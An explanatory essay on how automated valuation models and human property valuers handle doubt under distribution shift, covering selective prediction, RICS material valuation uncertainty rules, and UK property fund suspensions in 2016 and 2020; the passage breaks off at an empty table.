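# When AI systems should refuse to give an estimate under distribution shift

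## What can an estimator do when it doubts its own number?

An automated valuation model is software that estimates a property's sale price from records of past sales, without a valuer assessing the individual house. Lenders, online property sites and tax assessors use such software. Suppose a model trained on five years of sales in one town values a three-bedroom terraced house at £300,000. Then a shock stops the market. Viewings cease, lenders withdraw their mortgage offers, and nobody in the town completes a sale for two months. The model will still value the house at £300,000, because its inputs have not changed.

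Statisticians call the general problem distribution shift, meaning that the data a model is applied to differ from the data it learned from. It can arise wherever people use past cases to estimate new ones, in medicine, credit and engineering as well as housing. Housing is useful to study because human valuers faced the same problem without software and developed a formal response.

### Four responses

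An estimator that doubts its number, whether human or software, has four options. It can withhold the number. It can flag the number, reporting £300,000 with a warning that the figure is less reliable than usual. It can widen the number into a range, say £240,000 to £320,000. Or it can hand the case to someone else, such as a surveyor who visits the house. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) surveys much the same options, but groups warnings and ranges together as ways of informing the user and also includes handing a case to a second model.

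Valuers who doubt a figure can still report it with a flag, called a declaration of material valuation uncertainty. This is a formal statement that the valuation is less certain than people would normally expect and accept. The rules come from the Red Book, the valuation standards of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS). According to RICS's *Material valuation uncertainty* (2025), a short note on those standards, valuers in such conditions "should still be able to make a judgement", provided that they explain its context. RICS's *Material Valuation Uncertainty* (2020), a set of criteria issued early in the pandemic, describes the declaration as a caution to anyone making decisions based on the reported value that they can rely on it less than usual. RPC's *Certainly Uncertain*, a law firm's note on the clause that valuers used at the time, quotes wording that asks for "a higher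 degree of caution" but adds that readers may still rely on the valuation. Some clients still misunderstood the clause, and O’Beirne, who chaired the Irish surveyors' forum on the subject, had to explain that it was "not a disclaimer but rather a disclosure".

When doubt about a figure stops anything, it usually stops a decision that depends on the figure rather than the estimate itself. A lender holds back a loan, or a property fund suspends withdrawals because nobody can confidently value its shares. Valuers have a practical reason to keep supplying the number. RICS points out that the law may require a company to value its buildings in its accounts whatever the state of the market, so a valuer who refused would leave the company unable to comply.

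Withholding an estimate protects the user from a bad number but leaves them with none. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tests twelve methods of putting ranges around engineering predictions and concludes that withholding "transfers the decision rather than resolving the uncertainty". It therefore recommends that operators plan how to handle withheld cases, whether by a conservative default, a safety margin, a human review or a fresh measurement. Some decisions leave no time for any of these. Ruggieri and Pugnana give collision detection in cars and medical emergencies as cases where withholding an estimate would itself do harm, and where an uncertain estimate, labelled as such, is better.

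If a range is wide enough, giving it is little different from withholding the estimate. One of the methods in the engineering tests returns an infinite range when past data cannot support a finite one, and Lawal and colleagues count that as giving no answer. Another method estimated the wear of a ship's gas turbine at speeds above any in its training data. Its ranges contained the true value every time, but they were twice as wide as the entire spread of values in the dataset, which the researchers call "a correct but useless statement". A valuation of "between £50,000 and £650,000" for the terraced house would likewise be correct but of no use to the lender.

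Handing a case over helps only if the next estimator has something the model lacks. Human experts often do, because they can draw on knowledge that never reached the model's inputs. A surveyor can see damp in a house and ask local agents about sales that fell through, which RICS accepts as relevant evidence. But if no house in the town has sold for two months, the surveyor has no recent prices either. In those conditions, a handover adds judgement and local information but doesn't make the estimate certain.

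### New houses, or new prices for the same house

The sensible response depends partly on what has shifted. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) write $X$ for the inputs and $Y$ for the right answer. For the valuation model, $X$ is the description of a house, such as its floor area, number of bedrooms and street, and $Y$ is its sale price. $P(X)$ is the mix of houses that come to market, and $P(Y \mid X)$ is the spread of prices for houses with a given description.

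Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. For example, a developer builds glass-fronted riverside flats in a town of brick terraces. Buyers would pay the same for such flats as before, but the model has seen almost none and has to extrapolate. Concept shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, whether or not the mix of houses changes too. For example, the same terraced house now sells for £260,000, but because every input is identical to last year's, the model still estimates £300,000, which is £40,000 too high.

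Cook County, Illinois, is a real case of the second kind. The county uses a machine-learning model to value homes for property tax, and the values stay fixed until the next reassessment while the market moves. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) followed the system as it reached three parts of the county in successive years. In the southern suburbs, prices in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, while prices in the most expensive fifth rose by about a quarter. The model valued each neighbourhood at roughly the level its prices had reached. In 2023 the boom stalled where it had been fastest, and the new values were higher than what homes there sold for. In Chicago, prices in the fast-rising neighbourhoods kept rising, and the same algorithm produced values that were too low. The direction of the error depended on what the market did next, which even careful analysis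 of the earlier sales could not have revealed.

The shift in Cook County was milder than a halt in sales would be. Houses there kept selling, so anyone could find the error by comparing assessed values with sale prices. If a shock halts sales, prices may have fallen by a tenth or not at all, and there is no $Y$ to check against until somebody buys a house. When sales resume, the first may be of unusual houses, or of ordinary houses whose owners had to sell, so the mix of houses sold may have changed along with prices.

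The two kinds of shift are also harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value where the old and new inputs do not overlap. For example, if no riverside flat ever sold in the old data, there is no old price for one, and the question of whether that price has changed has no answer. To get around this, Chen and Xia pair each new case with old cases close to it and compare their outcomes. A valuer does something similar when pricing the first riverside flat by adjusting the prices of the nearest modern flats in the old records.

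### Giving an estimate for seven houses out of ten

An estimator can give its number in some cases and withhold it in others. Machine-learning researchers call this selective prediction, in which a rule decides which cases the model answers. Ruggieri and Pugnana write the model as a function $f$ and the rule as a function $g$. The user gets the estimate when $g(x) = 1$ and nothing when $g(x) = 0$. For house prices, the rule commonly uses an estimate of how much the prices of similar houses vary, and the system answers when that estimate is below a threshold.

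Two quantities describe how such a system performs. Coverage is the share of cases that receive an estimate. Selective risk is the average error on those cases alone. With $\ell$ for the size of an error,

$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(X)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(X)]}.$$

For example, a system might receive ten houses to value. It gives estimates for seven ordinary terraces. Four estimates are too high, by £5,000, £5,000, £10,000 and £15,000, and three are too low, by £10,000, £10,000 and £15,000. It withholds estimates for a converted chapel, a farmhouse and a flat above a shop, where it would have missed by £30,000, £45,000 and £55,000. Coverage is seven out of ten, or 0.7. The seven errors add up to £70,000, so the selective risk, which is the average error on the houses it valued, is £10,000. Answering all ten would have raised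 the average error to £20,000.

Selective risk, the average error on the cases a system answers, means little without coverage, the share of cases it answers. A system that gave an estimate for only the easiest house in the town would have a very low selective risk but be almost useless. How many houses it should answer for depends on how much harm a wrong estimate does compared with a missing one.

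If every price in the town now falls by £40,000, the descriptions of the houses stay the same, so the rule picks out the same seven terraces as before unless somebody retrains the model or resets the threshold. Coverage is still 0.7, but all seven estimates are now too high, by between £25,000 and £55,000, and the selective risk has risen from £10,000 to £40,000. The system's output is the same as it was the day before. The same threshold therefore has one selective risk in last year's market and another in this year's. This is why *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which proposes a selective method for decisions made with language models, defines selective risk separately for each data distribution that the model is applied to.

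Covariate shift can also spoil the rule, but in a different way. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested selective classifiers, which choose among categories instead of estimating a price, on photographs corrupted at five levels of severity and on cancer images from a hospital system that had contributed no training data. The stronger the shift, the further the classifiers fell short of what the best possible choice of cases would have achieved. Overall accuracy was bound to fall, but more worryingly, the classifiers became less reliable at withholding the hard cases, so they kept answering confidently where they were wrong.

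### Ordinary uncertainty and doubt about the model

Even in a quiet market, two near-identical houses on one street can sell for different prices because one buyer was in a hurry or one kitchen was new. A model can learn the size of this scatter from its past errors. If nine in ten of its estimates for terraces have been within £25,000 of the sale price, £275,000 to £325,000 is a reasonable range for the £300,000 house. This works even when the errors are large. After Cook County's reassessments, Liu found that values missed sale prices by an average of 15.9% in the northern suburbs and 28.0% in Chicago, and an assessor who knows those figures can allow for them.

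After the shock the same arithmetic gives the same range, and the sale at £260,000 falls outside it. The assumption that past errors are a guide to present ones has failed. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) use the term "validity uncertainty" for doubt about whether a model still applies where someone is using it. They distinguish it from random noise, the effects of limited data and flaws in the model's design. Ten more years of pre-shock sales would reduce the town model's uncertainty from limited data, but not its validity uncertainty. The researchers also note that most methods of measuring uncertainty are calibrated only on the assumption that new cases come from the same source as the old.

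The engineering tests give some idea of how much these ranges depend on that assumption. Lawal and colleagues asked for ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The share that do is the interval coverage, which differs from the coverage of a selective system. On new cases from familiar conditions, the methods that set their ranges using errors on held-out past cases reached at least 94.6% interval coverage on every dataset. On cases beyond the training conditions, the eleven methods that always return a range averaged between 40% and 75%. Most of the drop came from extrapolation, where inputs lay outside the range of the training data. Interval coverage was higher, averaging 81%, on two datasets where the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed instead. That is only two datasets, however, and a check based only on inputs cannot detect a change that doesn't affect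 them.

Valuers draw much the same line, but they have been vague about where it falls. French and Gabrielli note in *Uncertainty in Valuation* that, under RICS guidance, valuers were asked to report uncertainty "greater than normal", though no RICS publication had defined normal uncertainty. The pandemic made the distinction more concrete. In Financial Reporter's *RICS removes Material Uncertainty Clause from residential valuations*, a practitioner cites two months of new sales evidence and concludes that the market has returned. The effect of rising unemployment on prices was still unknown, but the practitioner classed that as "standard market uncertainty". It concerned the future of a market that valuers could again observe.

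The usual machine-learning terms do not match this distinction. Researchers usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric, which is irreducible noise, and epistemic, which comes from lack of knowledge. A model that has seen only six farmhouses has epistemic uncertainty about farmhouses, and so does a model whose whole market has just stopped. But only the farmhouse problem is ordinary in the sense used here, because past errors on farmhouses will reveal it if there are enough of them. The usual grounds for withholding an estimate do not cover the stopped market either. Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish ambiguity rejection, for cases too close to call, from novelty rejection, for cases unlike the training data, such as patients younger than any the model learned from. The terraced house in the stopped market fits neither category, because it is the most familiar kind of house in the town and the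 model has valued hundreds like it.

For that house, the width of a wider range has to be based on something other than the model's record. The range of £240,000 to £320,000 would have contained the eventual price of £260,000, but only a person who remembered an earlier slump, or had heard of a buyer demanding a discount, would have had grounds to extend it downwards. Lawal and colleagues similarly argue that when engineers predict beyond their data, assurance has to come from known physical limits or a few new measurements. If they have neither, they can only withhold the prediction and leave the matter to human judgement. In a housing market the new measurements are sales, and the first few after the market reopens are more useful to the model than all the thousands from before it closed.

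## What must valuers do when market evidence fails?

Valuers build most of their figures from recent sales. RICS's current Red Book defines market value as the estimated amount for which a property should change hands on the valuation date between a willing buyer and a willing seller. The two must be unconnected, well informed and under no compulsion, and the property must have been properly marketed. RICS describes the result as the figure in "a hypothetical contract of sale", so a house has a market value even on a day when nobody is buying houses. But the figure must reflect the market on that day, so a valuer cannot simply report what the house would have fetched before a shock.

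### Working from other people's sales

To value a house, a valuer finds recent sales of similar houses, called comparables, and adjusts each price for the differences. The property magazine Estates Gazette advises using several, because there is rarely a "perfect" comparable. Suppose a valuer assesses the £300,000 terraced house just before the shock. One similar house sold last month for £310,000, but it has a loft conversion that the valuer thinks added £15,000. Another sold last month for £290,000, about £10,000 less than it would have fetched on a quieter road. A third, almost identical, sold nine months ago for £290,000, and prices in the town have risen by about £15,000 since. The adjusted prices are £295,000, £300,000 and £305,000, and the valuer reports £300,000.

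Two months after sales stop, the valuer can still adjust for the loft and the road, since buyers' tastes have probably not changed much. But to bring the three prices up to date, the valuer also needs to know how far the market has moved since the shock, and only new sales would show that directly. The missing adjustment could be nothing or a fall of £40,000. Because it is much the same for every comparable, collecting more old sales doesn't average the error away.

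Real valuations involve more judgement than this, even in a working market. *Rowland Phillip Bratt v Nigel Lawson Jones* (Vos, Baker and Snowden, 2025), a Court of Appeal judgment, describes one in detail. A landowner and a developer could not agree on the value of a site near Banbury with permission for 82 homes. The owner's surveyor put it at £8 million and the developer's at £1,766,000. Jones, the independent valuer they appointed, relied mainly on one sale of similar land nearby. He added £795,000 to its price for the unusual costs its buyer expected in preparing the ground. He then subtracted about £1.87 million for such costs at the site he was valuing, together with the cost of building homes there to a better than standard finish. He arrived at £4,075,000. The trial judge thought Jones should have subtracted only about half the cost of the better finish, because he had allowed nothing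 for it at the other site. After that and a smaller correction, the judge put the correct value at £4,746,860.

Jones's comparable sold in April 2014, ten months after the date for which he was valuing the land. He could use it only because a dispute over access had delayed his work for almost two years. Few clients would wait that long, and a mortgage lender can't.

### How far apart careful valuers usually are

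Jones's figure was 14.15% below the judge's. The landowner sued him for negligence and lost, because English courts accept that careful valuers can disagree. Most professionals answer for how they did their work, but Estates Gazette's *PP 2010/83* (2010) explains that courts usually judge valuers by the figure they reached. The courts have therefore had to decide how far out a figure can be. The usual reference is the High Court's *K/S Lincoln v CB Richard Ellis* (2010), a dispute over the valuations of four hotels. The judge dismissed the claim because the valuations were within a 10% margin, and drew three general margins from earlier cases:

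| Property | Normal margin, either way |
|---|---|
| Standard house | As low as 5% |
| One-off property | Usually 10% |
| Property with exceptional features | 15%, or sometimes more |

For the £300,000 terraced house, a 5% margin runs from £285,000 to £315,000. This is a useful but rough measure of ordinary uncertainty. Vos and colleagues held that the margin is a question of fact to be settled on the evidence in each case, and that the percentages are not a legal test. They traced the 10% figure to a case reported in 1977. The judge in that case was repeating evidence from two of the valuers' witnesses, which the other side had not disputed. The figure began as professional opinion and was not derived by comparing valuations with sale prices.

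The margins describe how far valuers differ from one another, not how far they are from the right figure. The court in 1977 placed the margin around the figure that a careful valuer would have reached at the time, and expressly excluded a figure that "with hindsight, proves to be right". If the market stops, every valuer in the town has the same old sales to work from. They might all value the terraced house within 5% of £300,000 and all be about £40,000 too high, so their agreement would not be evidence that they were right.

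### What the Red Book requires

RICS divides the Red Book into mandatory standards and advisory guidance. The rule on declaring uncertainty is in VPS 6, the mandatory standard on valuation reports. RICS's *Red Book Global Standards incorporating IVS* (2024) explains that this standard was numbered VPS 3 until the current edition took effect on 31 January 2025. Older documents therefore cite VPS 3, which is now the standard on valuation methods.

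Under VPS 6, a valuer must comment on uncertainty when it is material. RICS doesn't set a percentage for the uncertainty that people would normally expect and accept, so the court margins are the closest numerical guide. RICS requires the comment because clients will otherwise assume that the figure deserves the usual weight, although all valuations are opinions and "a valuation is not a fact". If that assumption is wrong and the report doesn't correct it, the report is misleading, even if the valuer did everything else properly. RICS therefore tells valuers not to treat a declaration as an admission of weakness.

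English law has reached a similar result in at least one case. Vos and colleagues recount an earlier appeal, *Merivale Moore*, about a planned development in London's West End. The court found that the valuer had not been negligent in choosing the rent and yield (a property's annual income as a percentage of its price), but was liable for failing to warn the buyer about how reliable the yield was.

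In its guidance note VPGA 10, RICS lists the three most common circumstances in which material uncertainty arises. The first is a property so unusual, or in so small a market, that there are few or no relevant sales. The second is that the client or the circumstances restrict what the valuer can find out, and no reasonable assumption can fill the gap. The third is significant market disruption after an unforeseen financial, legal, political or natural event. The data may then be inconsistent or missing, or the valuer may face "highly abnormal or unexpected" circumstances.

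These circumstances include both covariate and concept shift. The converted chapel, with its unfamiliar inputs, fits the first circumstance, and the terraced house in the stopped market, where only the price may have changed, fits the third. A valuer makes the same declaration for both, so a lender learns very little from the declaration alone and has to read the valuer's explanation to find out what has gone wrong.

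RICS therefore asks for more than a standard caveat. In the previous edition, it said that such caveats were not normally acceptable. It now accepts common wording about an event if the valuer adds specific commentary on the circumstances of the valuation. It warns that standard clauses on their own can "devalue or bring into question the authority of the advice". This part is guidance, so it has less force than the duty to declare.

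The commentary has to be about how well the evidence supports today's figure. RICS says that it should not concern the general risk that the market will move in future, since every property carries that risk and buyers already allow for it in what they pay. It gives the example of an investment property with a very uncertain future income. If plenty of similar properties have sold at consistent prices, the valuer knows what buyers will pay for that uncertainty, and there may be no reason to declare anything.

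The Red Book does leave valuers some room to stop. If important information still needs checking, the valuer must tell the client not to rely on the figure until someone has checked it. For valuations that support loans, RICS also requires valuers to reconsider whether to proceed if it becomes clear that their investigations will not produce a credible valuation, if important information from third parties is missing, or if they cannot carry out the necessary inspections. These triggers mostly concern what a valuer can find out about a property. RICS does not list a market without sales, although it says the list is not exhaustive.

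### The three criteria of May 2020

Early in the pandemic, RICS condensed the rules then in force into three criteria for declaring material uncertainty:

1. One or more unforeseen events have disrupted markets, and the valuer faces either inconsistent or missing data or "an unprecedented set of circumstances".
2. The uncertainty in the valuation is greater than people would normally expect and accept.
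3. The valuer needs to signal the extra subjectivity expressly in the report.

The third criterion is more a duty than a test, so the decision depends on the first two. RICS wrote the criteria for a pandemic, so they are narrower than VPGA 10. The chapel in a quiet market would fail the first criterion, though a valuer could still declare uncertainty about its value under the Red Book.

Unprecedented circumstances are enough to meet the first criterion, even if no data are missing. RICS expected that in practice valuers might worry more about the circumstances than about the data. That is sensible, because a disrupted market can still produce a few sales that don't show where prices are heading. But "unprecedented" was an awkward word for a recurring problem, since a second pandemic would not strictly qualify. The current Red Book uses the wider phrase "highly abnormal or unexpected".

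Unlike the rule in a selective-prediction system, RICS's criteria contain no numerical threshold, such as a minimum number of recent sales or a maximum spread in their prices. Two competent valuers could therefore disagree about whether the same evidence calls for a declaration. But valuers can also take account of things that nobody has put into a dataset, such as lenders withdrawing their offers last week.

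### Finding a figure without recent sales

A valuer who makes a declaration still has to arrive at a number. When direct evidence is short, the valuer can use other kinds, such as the cash-flow projections, discount rates and yields that RICS mentions in its 2020 paper. Rents are especially useful because tenants usually keep paying them when sales stop. Turning rent into a price is difficult because it depends on the yield buyers want, which valuers learn largely from sales. A building that earns £1 million a year is worth £20 million if buyers accept a yield of 5%, but about £16.7 million if they want 6%. An income-based valuation therefore uses fresh evidence about the building's earnings, but may still rely on old evidence about what buyers will pay for them.

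*Meeting challenge of accurate valuations in extreme conditions* (Petrie, 2026) describes a valuer in Jamaica who wrote to RICS after Hurricane Melissa to ask how anyone could value property accurately when most of the infrastructure was damaged and nobody knew who would repair it, or when. RICS's expert working group on valuation standards agreed that uncertainty wording was appropriate, but that a standard caveat was "too simplistic" by itself. Petrie suggests checking the figure by a second method, asking another valuer to review it, and agreeing special assumptions with the client. A special assumption treats something as true that is not true on the valuation date. For example, a valuer might report what a damaged hotel would be worth if it were already repaired.

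Special assumptions help when the uncertainty is between a few definite possibilities. In VPGA 10, RICS allows valuers to report separate values for different, well-defined circumstances, as long as the assumptions are realistic. Special assumptions help less when nobody knows how far prices have fallen, because the valuer would then be assuming the answer. Petrie accepts that a valuer may not arrive at the correct figure even with all these measures, and notes that RICS has no guidance specific to such conditions and does not currently plan to write any.

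### Dubai, June 2026

In *Dubai Residential REIT re-Valuation, Dubai, UAE* (2026), the property consultancy JLL declared uncertainty but still supplied the figures. It prepared the valuation so that Dubai Residential REIT, a listed property fund, could comply with the rules for such funds. The portfolio has 41 groups of properties containing 37,781 units, mostly homes but also shops and workers' rooms.

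JLL valued them as at 30 June 2026, four months after war began in Iran and the wider Middle East on 28 February. It wrote that the war's implications "are unknown and may cause market conditions to change quickly", or might halt the market. It therefore declared material valuation uncertainty, asked for "a higher degree of caution" than normal, and advised the fund to keep the valuation under regular review. Yet it gave a single figure for each group, in line with RICS's guidance against using ranges to disclose uncertainty. It valued The Gardens, a group of apartment buildings, at AED 3,398,500,000 (about $925 million) and Dubai Wharf 1, a building of 128 units, at AED 225,650,000. A reader who saw only the Dubai Wharf 1 figure, given to the nearest ten thousand dirhams, could not tell that JLL had doubts about it.

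JLL still had sales to work from. TradeArabia's *Dubai property demand rebounds after market trough in March* (2026) put the low point three months before the valuation date. According to Zawya's *Dubai residential sector records $60bln sales in H1; June signals sharp recovery*, the number of home sales in the first half of 2026 was just under 14% lower than a year earlier, and their total value was 15.7% lower. The average price per sale therefore fell by only about 2%, though the mix of homes may have changed. JLL's declaration is easier to justify by the abnormal circumstances than by missing data. It is still defensible, since one month of recovery during a war is weak evidence of where prices have settled.

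The wording is weaker than the decision. JLL named the event and its date, but used the same clause for all 41 groups. It valued individual apartments and villas from comparable sales, and whole buildings and estates from their expected income. A halt in sales would affect those two kinds of evidence differently, but the clause doesn't show which figures need the most caution. It also focuses on what the market may do next, which comes close to the general risk that RICS tells valuers to leave out.

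Some of the wording also appears to be stock. The clause cites VPS 3, eighteen months after the rule moved to VPS 6. Elsewhere in the valuation, JLL says the client supplied no environmental, social and governance information, and so attaches "less certainty and a higher degree of caution" to the result, which is almost word for word what it wrote about the war. A reader could not tell from this wording whether a warning concerned missing client information or a conflict that might close the market.

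RICS took a different approach to the same war, neither telling valuers to declare uncertainty nor discouraging them from doing so. In its 2026 statement on the Middle East, which did not cover Iran, it reported its members' view that markets were functioning "to a greater or lesser extent of normality", depending on the country and property type. It referred valuers to VPS 6, VPGA 10, Petrie's article and its guidance on comparables, which has a section on shortages of evidence. This does not contradict JLL, which was judging one portfolio in one city. But if conditions varied as much as RICS's members reported, valuers needed to explain how the war affected each kind of property, which a shared clause could not do.

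### Farmland after the 2024 budget

Government policy can also change a property's value when the property itself has not changed. On 30 October 2024 the UK government announced that from 6 April 2026 it would limit full relief from inheritance tax to the first £1 million of a person's farm and business property. Above that, heirs would pay 20%, half the standard rate. Valuers asked RICS whether they should declare material uncertainty when valuing farms.

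The question was fair because, on the day after the announcement, every recorded farmland sale was from before it. If some buyers had been paying extra for land because of the tax relief, the same field might now be worth less, but there were no new sales from which to measure the drop. This would be concept shift, and RICS's list of causes includes both "legal" and "political" events. But the rules would not change for another seventeen months, and the announcement had not stopped anyone from buying or selling.

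RICS's *Recent budget announcements on agricultural property relief and business property relief* told valuers to decide case by case whether uncertainty was material or general, and to record their reasons. They could cover general uncertainty in their ordinary comments on the market. A case-by-case approach makes sense for farmland, because the tax change mattered far more to some farms than to others. A £700,000 smallholding was below the limit if its owner had no other qualifying property. On a £3 million farm, leaving aside other allowances, the heirs would owe 20% of the £2 million above the limit, or £400,000.

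On 23 December 2025 the government changed the policy again, announcing that it would raise the limit from £1 million to £2.5 million (*Changes to agricultural property relief and business property relief*, 2025). The tax on the same £3 million farm fell to £100,000. Valuers who had marked farms down in 2025 because of the £1 million limit had allowed for a rule that never took effect. Their valuations were not necessarily wrong, because market value is the price on the valuation date, and buyers in 2025 also expected the £1 million limit.

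## What happened when valuers declared uncertainty, and were the warnings accurate?

Most people who receive a valuation with a warning can wait for a better one, but an open-ended property fund has less choice. It pools savers' money to buy offices, shops and warehouses, and divides ownership into units. Investors who want to leave sell their units back to the fund, at a price that depends on the latest valuation of its buildings. Many UK funds offer to buy units back every working day, although nobody can sell an office block in a day. When the valuer doubts the figure, the fund's manager has to deal in units at a doubtful price or stop dealing.

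UK managers faced this problem after the referendum on EU membership in June 2016, when most of the funds that dealt daily stayed open, and again at the start of the pandemic in March 2020, when most of them closed within days.

### The clauses of 2016

*A review of real estate fund behaviour following the EU referendum* (Forbes, 2017) describes a meeting that the Association of Real Estate Funds (AREF), a trade body, organised a month before the vote. At the meeting, valuers told the managers of most retail funds (those open to the general public) that a vote to leave would probably lower values, but that nobody would be able to say by how much. The valuation firms agreed the wording of an uncertainty clause before the vote, on 13 June, without formal input from RICS.

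Ten days later the UK voted to leave the EU, and some independent valuers added clauses declaring uncertainty to their valuations of the funds' buildings. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, was monitoring fifteen retail funds that let investors buy and sell daily. According to the FCA's *Illiquid assets and open-ended investment funds* (2017), investors withdrew 4.1% of those funds' combined value in eight working days, and about 8% from the worst-hit fund. The week before the vote, the largest funds had held only 5% to 15% of their assets in cash.

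Nine of the fifteen managers cut their property values by between 4% and 15%. Between 4 and 7 July, six managers suspended funds worth a total of about £14.6 billion, so that nobody could join or leave. Henderson, Standard Life and M&G cut their prices first and suspended within a fortnight. Legal & General stayed open with prices 15% lower, as Funds Europe reported at the time. Aberdeen imposed a further deduction of 17% on leavers and closed for only five days, so that investors who had asked to leave could change their minds. Aviva was the last to reopen, on 15 December, after 163 days by Estates Gazette's count.

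Forbes reports that commercial property values fell by slightly under 5% in the quarter after the vote and then recovered quickly. Investors who left a fund at a discount of 15% or 17% gave up far more than the market lost. The discounts may still have been justified, because managers were not all trying to estimate the same thing. Some wanted to correct valuations that lagged behind the market. Others wanted a price that reflected what their buildings would fetch in a hurried sale, which could be well below market value for a fund short of cash. But investors' advisers complained that managers had not explained their calculations convincingly, so an investor could not easily tell what the discount was for.

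The valuers' uncertainty clauses added to the confusion. Under the FCA's rules, a manager who thought a valuation was out of date had to agree a fair value with the valuer. Some managers concluded that an uncertainty clause allowed or even obliged them to cut the price. Others reasoned that a valuer who had just declared uncertainty could not agree to a new figure, so the managers had no power to change the old one. One depositary, a firm that oversees a fund's manager on behalf of its investors, accepted opposite conclusions from two managers because it thought the rules were unclear. The FCA later found, in its *Review of property funds and liquidity risks*, that managers had generally not planned properly for valuing buildings in a stressed market.

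Despite the valuers' uncertainty clauses, the funds closed in 2016 more because they lacked cash than because the values of their buildings were in doubt. Waghorn and Mitchell (2020), writing for the UK actuaries' professional body, explain that fear of falling prices increased withdrawals until some funds could not meet them. Suspending withdrawals meant those funds did not have to sell buildings at whatever price they could get.

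### Who pays for a wrong price

Even a fund with plenty of cash has a reason to close if its valuations may be wrong. Suppose a fund has 100 investors with one unit each. Its valuer puts its buildings at £9 million and it has £1 million in cash, so a unit costs £100,000. Ten investors leave and take the whole £1 million. The buildings then turn out to have been worth 10% less, or £8.1 million. Each unit was therefore worth £91,000, and each leaver received £9,000 too much. The 90 investors who stayed now own £90,000 each instead of £91,000, so together they have lost the £90,000 that the leavers gained.

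A cautious discount moves money the other way if it is too large. If the manager had marked the buildings down by 20%, to £7.2 million, the unit price would have been £82,000. Each of the ten leavers would have received £9,000 too little, and each of the 90 who stayed would have gained £1,000. To avoid both overpaying and underpaying the leavers, the manager would need to know what the buildings are worth, which is uncertain.

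In practice, these transfers favour the investors who leave. They might roughly even out over the years if prices were too high as often as too low and investors left at random, but Forbes notes that valuations tend to lag behind the market and that investors tend to leave when it is falling, which is when a lagging valuation is too high. Those who leave first are also paid from the fund's cash, while later leavers depend on the sale of buildings. This gives everyone a reason to hurry. After Standard Life suspended its fund on 4 July 2016, most other retail funds saw withdrawal requests rise sharply, although Forbes could not tell whether they would have had to act anyway.

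Suspending a fund stops the transfer, but it also keeps investors who need their money from withdrawing it. Waghorn and Mitchell mention people who draw a regular retirement income from a property fund, and policies that pay a lump sum on death. An insurer that decides to make these payments during a suspension still has to choose a price, and someone has to take on the units.

### The 20% rule

In September 2019 the FCA announced a rule for non-UCITS retail schemes, which are funds that can sell units to the general public and invest entirely in buildings. Under the FCA's *Illiquid assets and open-ended funds and feedback to Consultation Paper CP18/27* (2019), the manager must suspend dealing if the fund's independent valuer declares material uncertainty about the value of buildings that make up at least 20% of the fund's assets.

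The manager can keep dealing only if there are reasonable grounds to think that suspension would not be in investors' best interests, and only if the depositary agrees. They must decide by the end of the second working day after the uncertainty reaches the threshold, and the manager must review the decision at least every two weeks. A lower price is not enough reason to stay open. The FCA argues that a discount changes the price without making anyone more certain of it. A discount may simply change who loses, as the example of the 100 investors shows.

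The original proposal had no such exception, and both valuers and fund managers strongly opposed it. They argued that the Red Book did not define material uncertainty clearly enough to trigger an automatic suspension, and valuers were uneasy that their opinion could suspend a fund. The FCA accepted that valuers who knew the consequences might become unwilling to declare uncertainty, which would have seriously weakened the rule because it depends on honest declarations. The exception reduces the pressure on valuers, since a declaration now forces a decision about suspension but does not settle it. Some pressure remains because the FCA still expected most funds in this position to suspend.

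The rule also sets a sharp cutoff, so a fund with 19% of its assets under a declaration can deal normally, while one with 20% has to suspend or justify staying open. If a fund has 20% of its money in a property fund that has suspended because a fifth of its own assets are under a declaration, the first fund must suspend too, although only 4% of its money (20% of 20%) is in buildings of uncertain value. The FCA kept this feature because tracing each fund's underlying buildings would take too long in a crisis, and it expected managers to use the exception in such cases.

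The rule depends on valuers' own standards, which it cites by paragraph number. The current text of the FCA's *COLL 7.2 Suspension and restart of dealings*, last updated in April 2026, still cites the duty to declare uncertainty under its old number, VPS 3, from the 2017 edition of the Red Book.

### March 2020

The rule was due to take effect on 30 September 2020, more than six months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March. A JLL valuer recalls in Estates Gazette's *How the industry collaborated to lift material uncertainty clauses* that the effect was visible first in hotels, then in shops and leisure property, and within a week across the whole market. On 17 March RICS recommended that valuers use a material uncertainty clause.

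Funds began to suspend redemptions the same day. In *Home truths*, Baxter-Derrington counted more than £10 billion locked in over 17 and 18 March, across nine property funds and the feeder funds that invest in them. Every manager cited the valuers' clause. By 3 April, funds that dealt monthly or quarterly had begun to suspend too, and the total had reached about £22 billion, according to CoStar News' *More UK Property Funds Suspend Redemptions, Bottling Up $27 Billion in Investment* (2020).

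Managers did not yet have to follow the 20% rule, and for some funds it would never be compulsory. But AREF's *Fund suspensions due to material valuation uncertainty* explains that existing rules required them to consider suspending, and many decided to do so. They also knew that the regulator, the FCA, had responded to the valuers' declarations by saying that "a fair and reasonable valuation" of the funds could not be established and that suspension was likely to be in investors' best interests.

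This went further than the valuers had, since they were still supplying figures. The *Property Fund Valuations Update* (2020), issued on 18 March by the Investment Association, the fund managers' trade body, stated that valuation firms "can no longer make reliable judgements on value", but two sentences later it stated that valuers could still make professional judgements, with less certainty than usual. A company could still use the figure in its accounts, but for a saver trying to leave a fund, the result was the same as if the valuer had refused to give one.

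In August 2020, while funds were still closed, the FCA proposed making investors give notice before they withdrew, so that funds would have time to sell buildings. A notice period helps a fund that is short of cash, but it doesn't make the value of its buildings any more certain. The FCA conceded in *Liquidity mismatch in authorised open-ended property funds* (2020) that doubt about valuations could still lead funds to suspend.

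### Lifting the warning

RICS set up a forum of leading valuers to decide when the general warning could end. Its members came from JLL, CBRE, Savills, Knight Frank and BNP Paribas, among others. The forum did not lift the warning all at once but went through the market by type of property. RICS (2021) gives the dates:

| Date | Property for which the forum stopped recommending a general declaration |
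|---|---|
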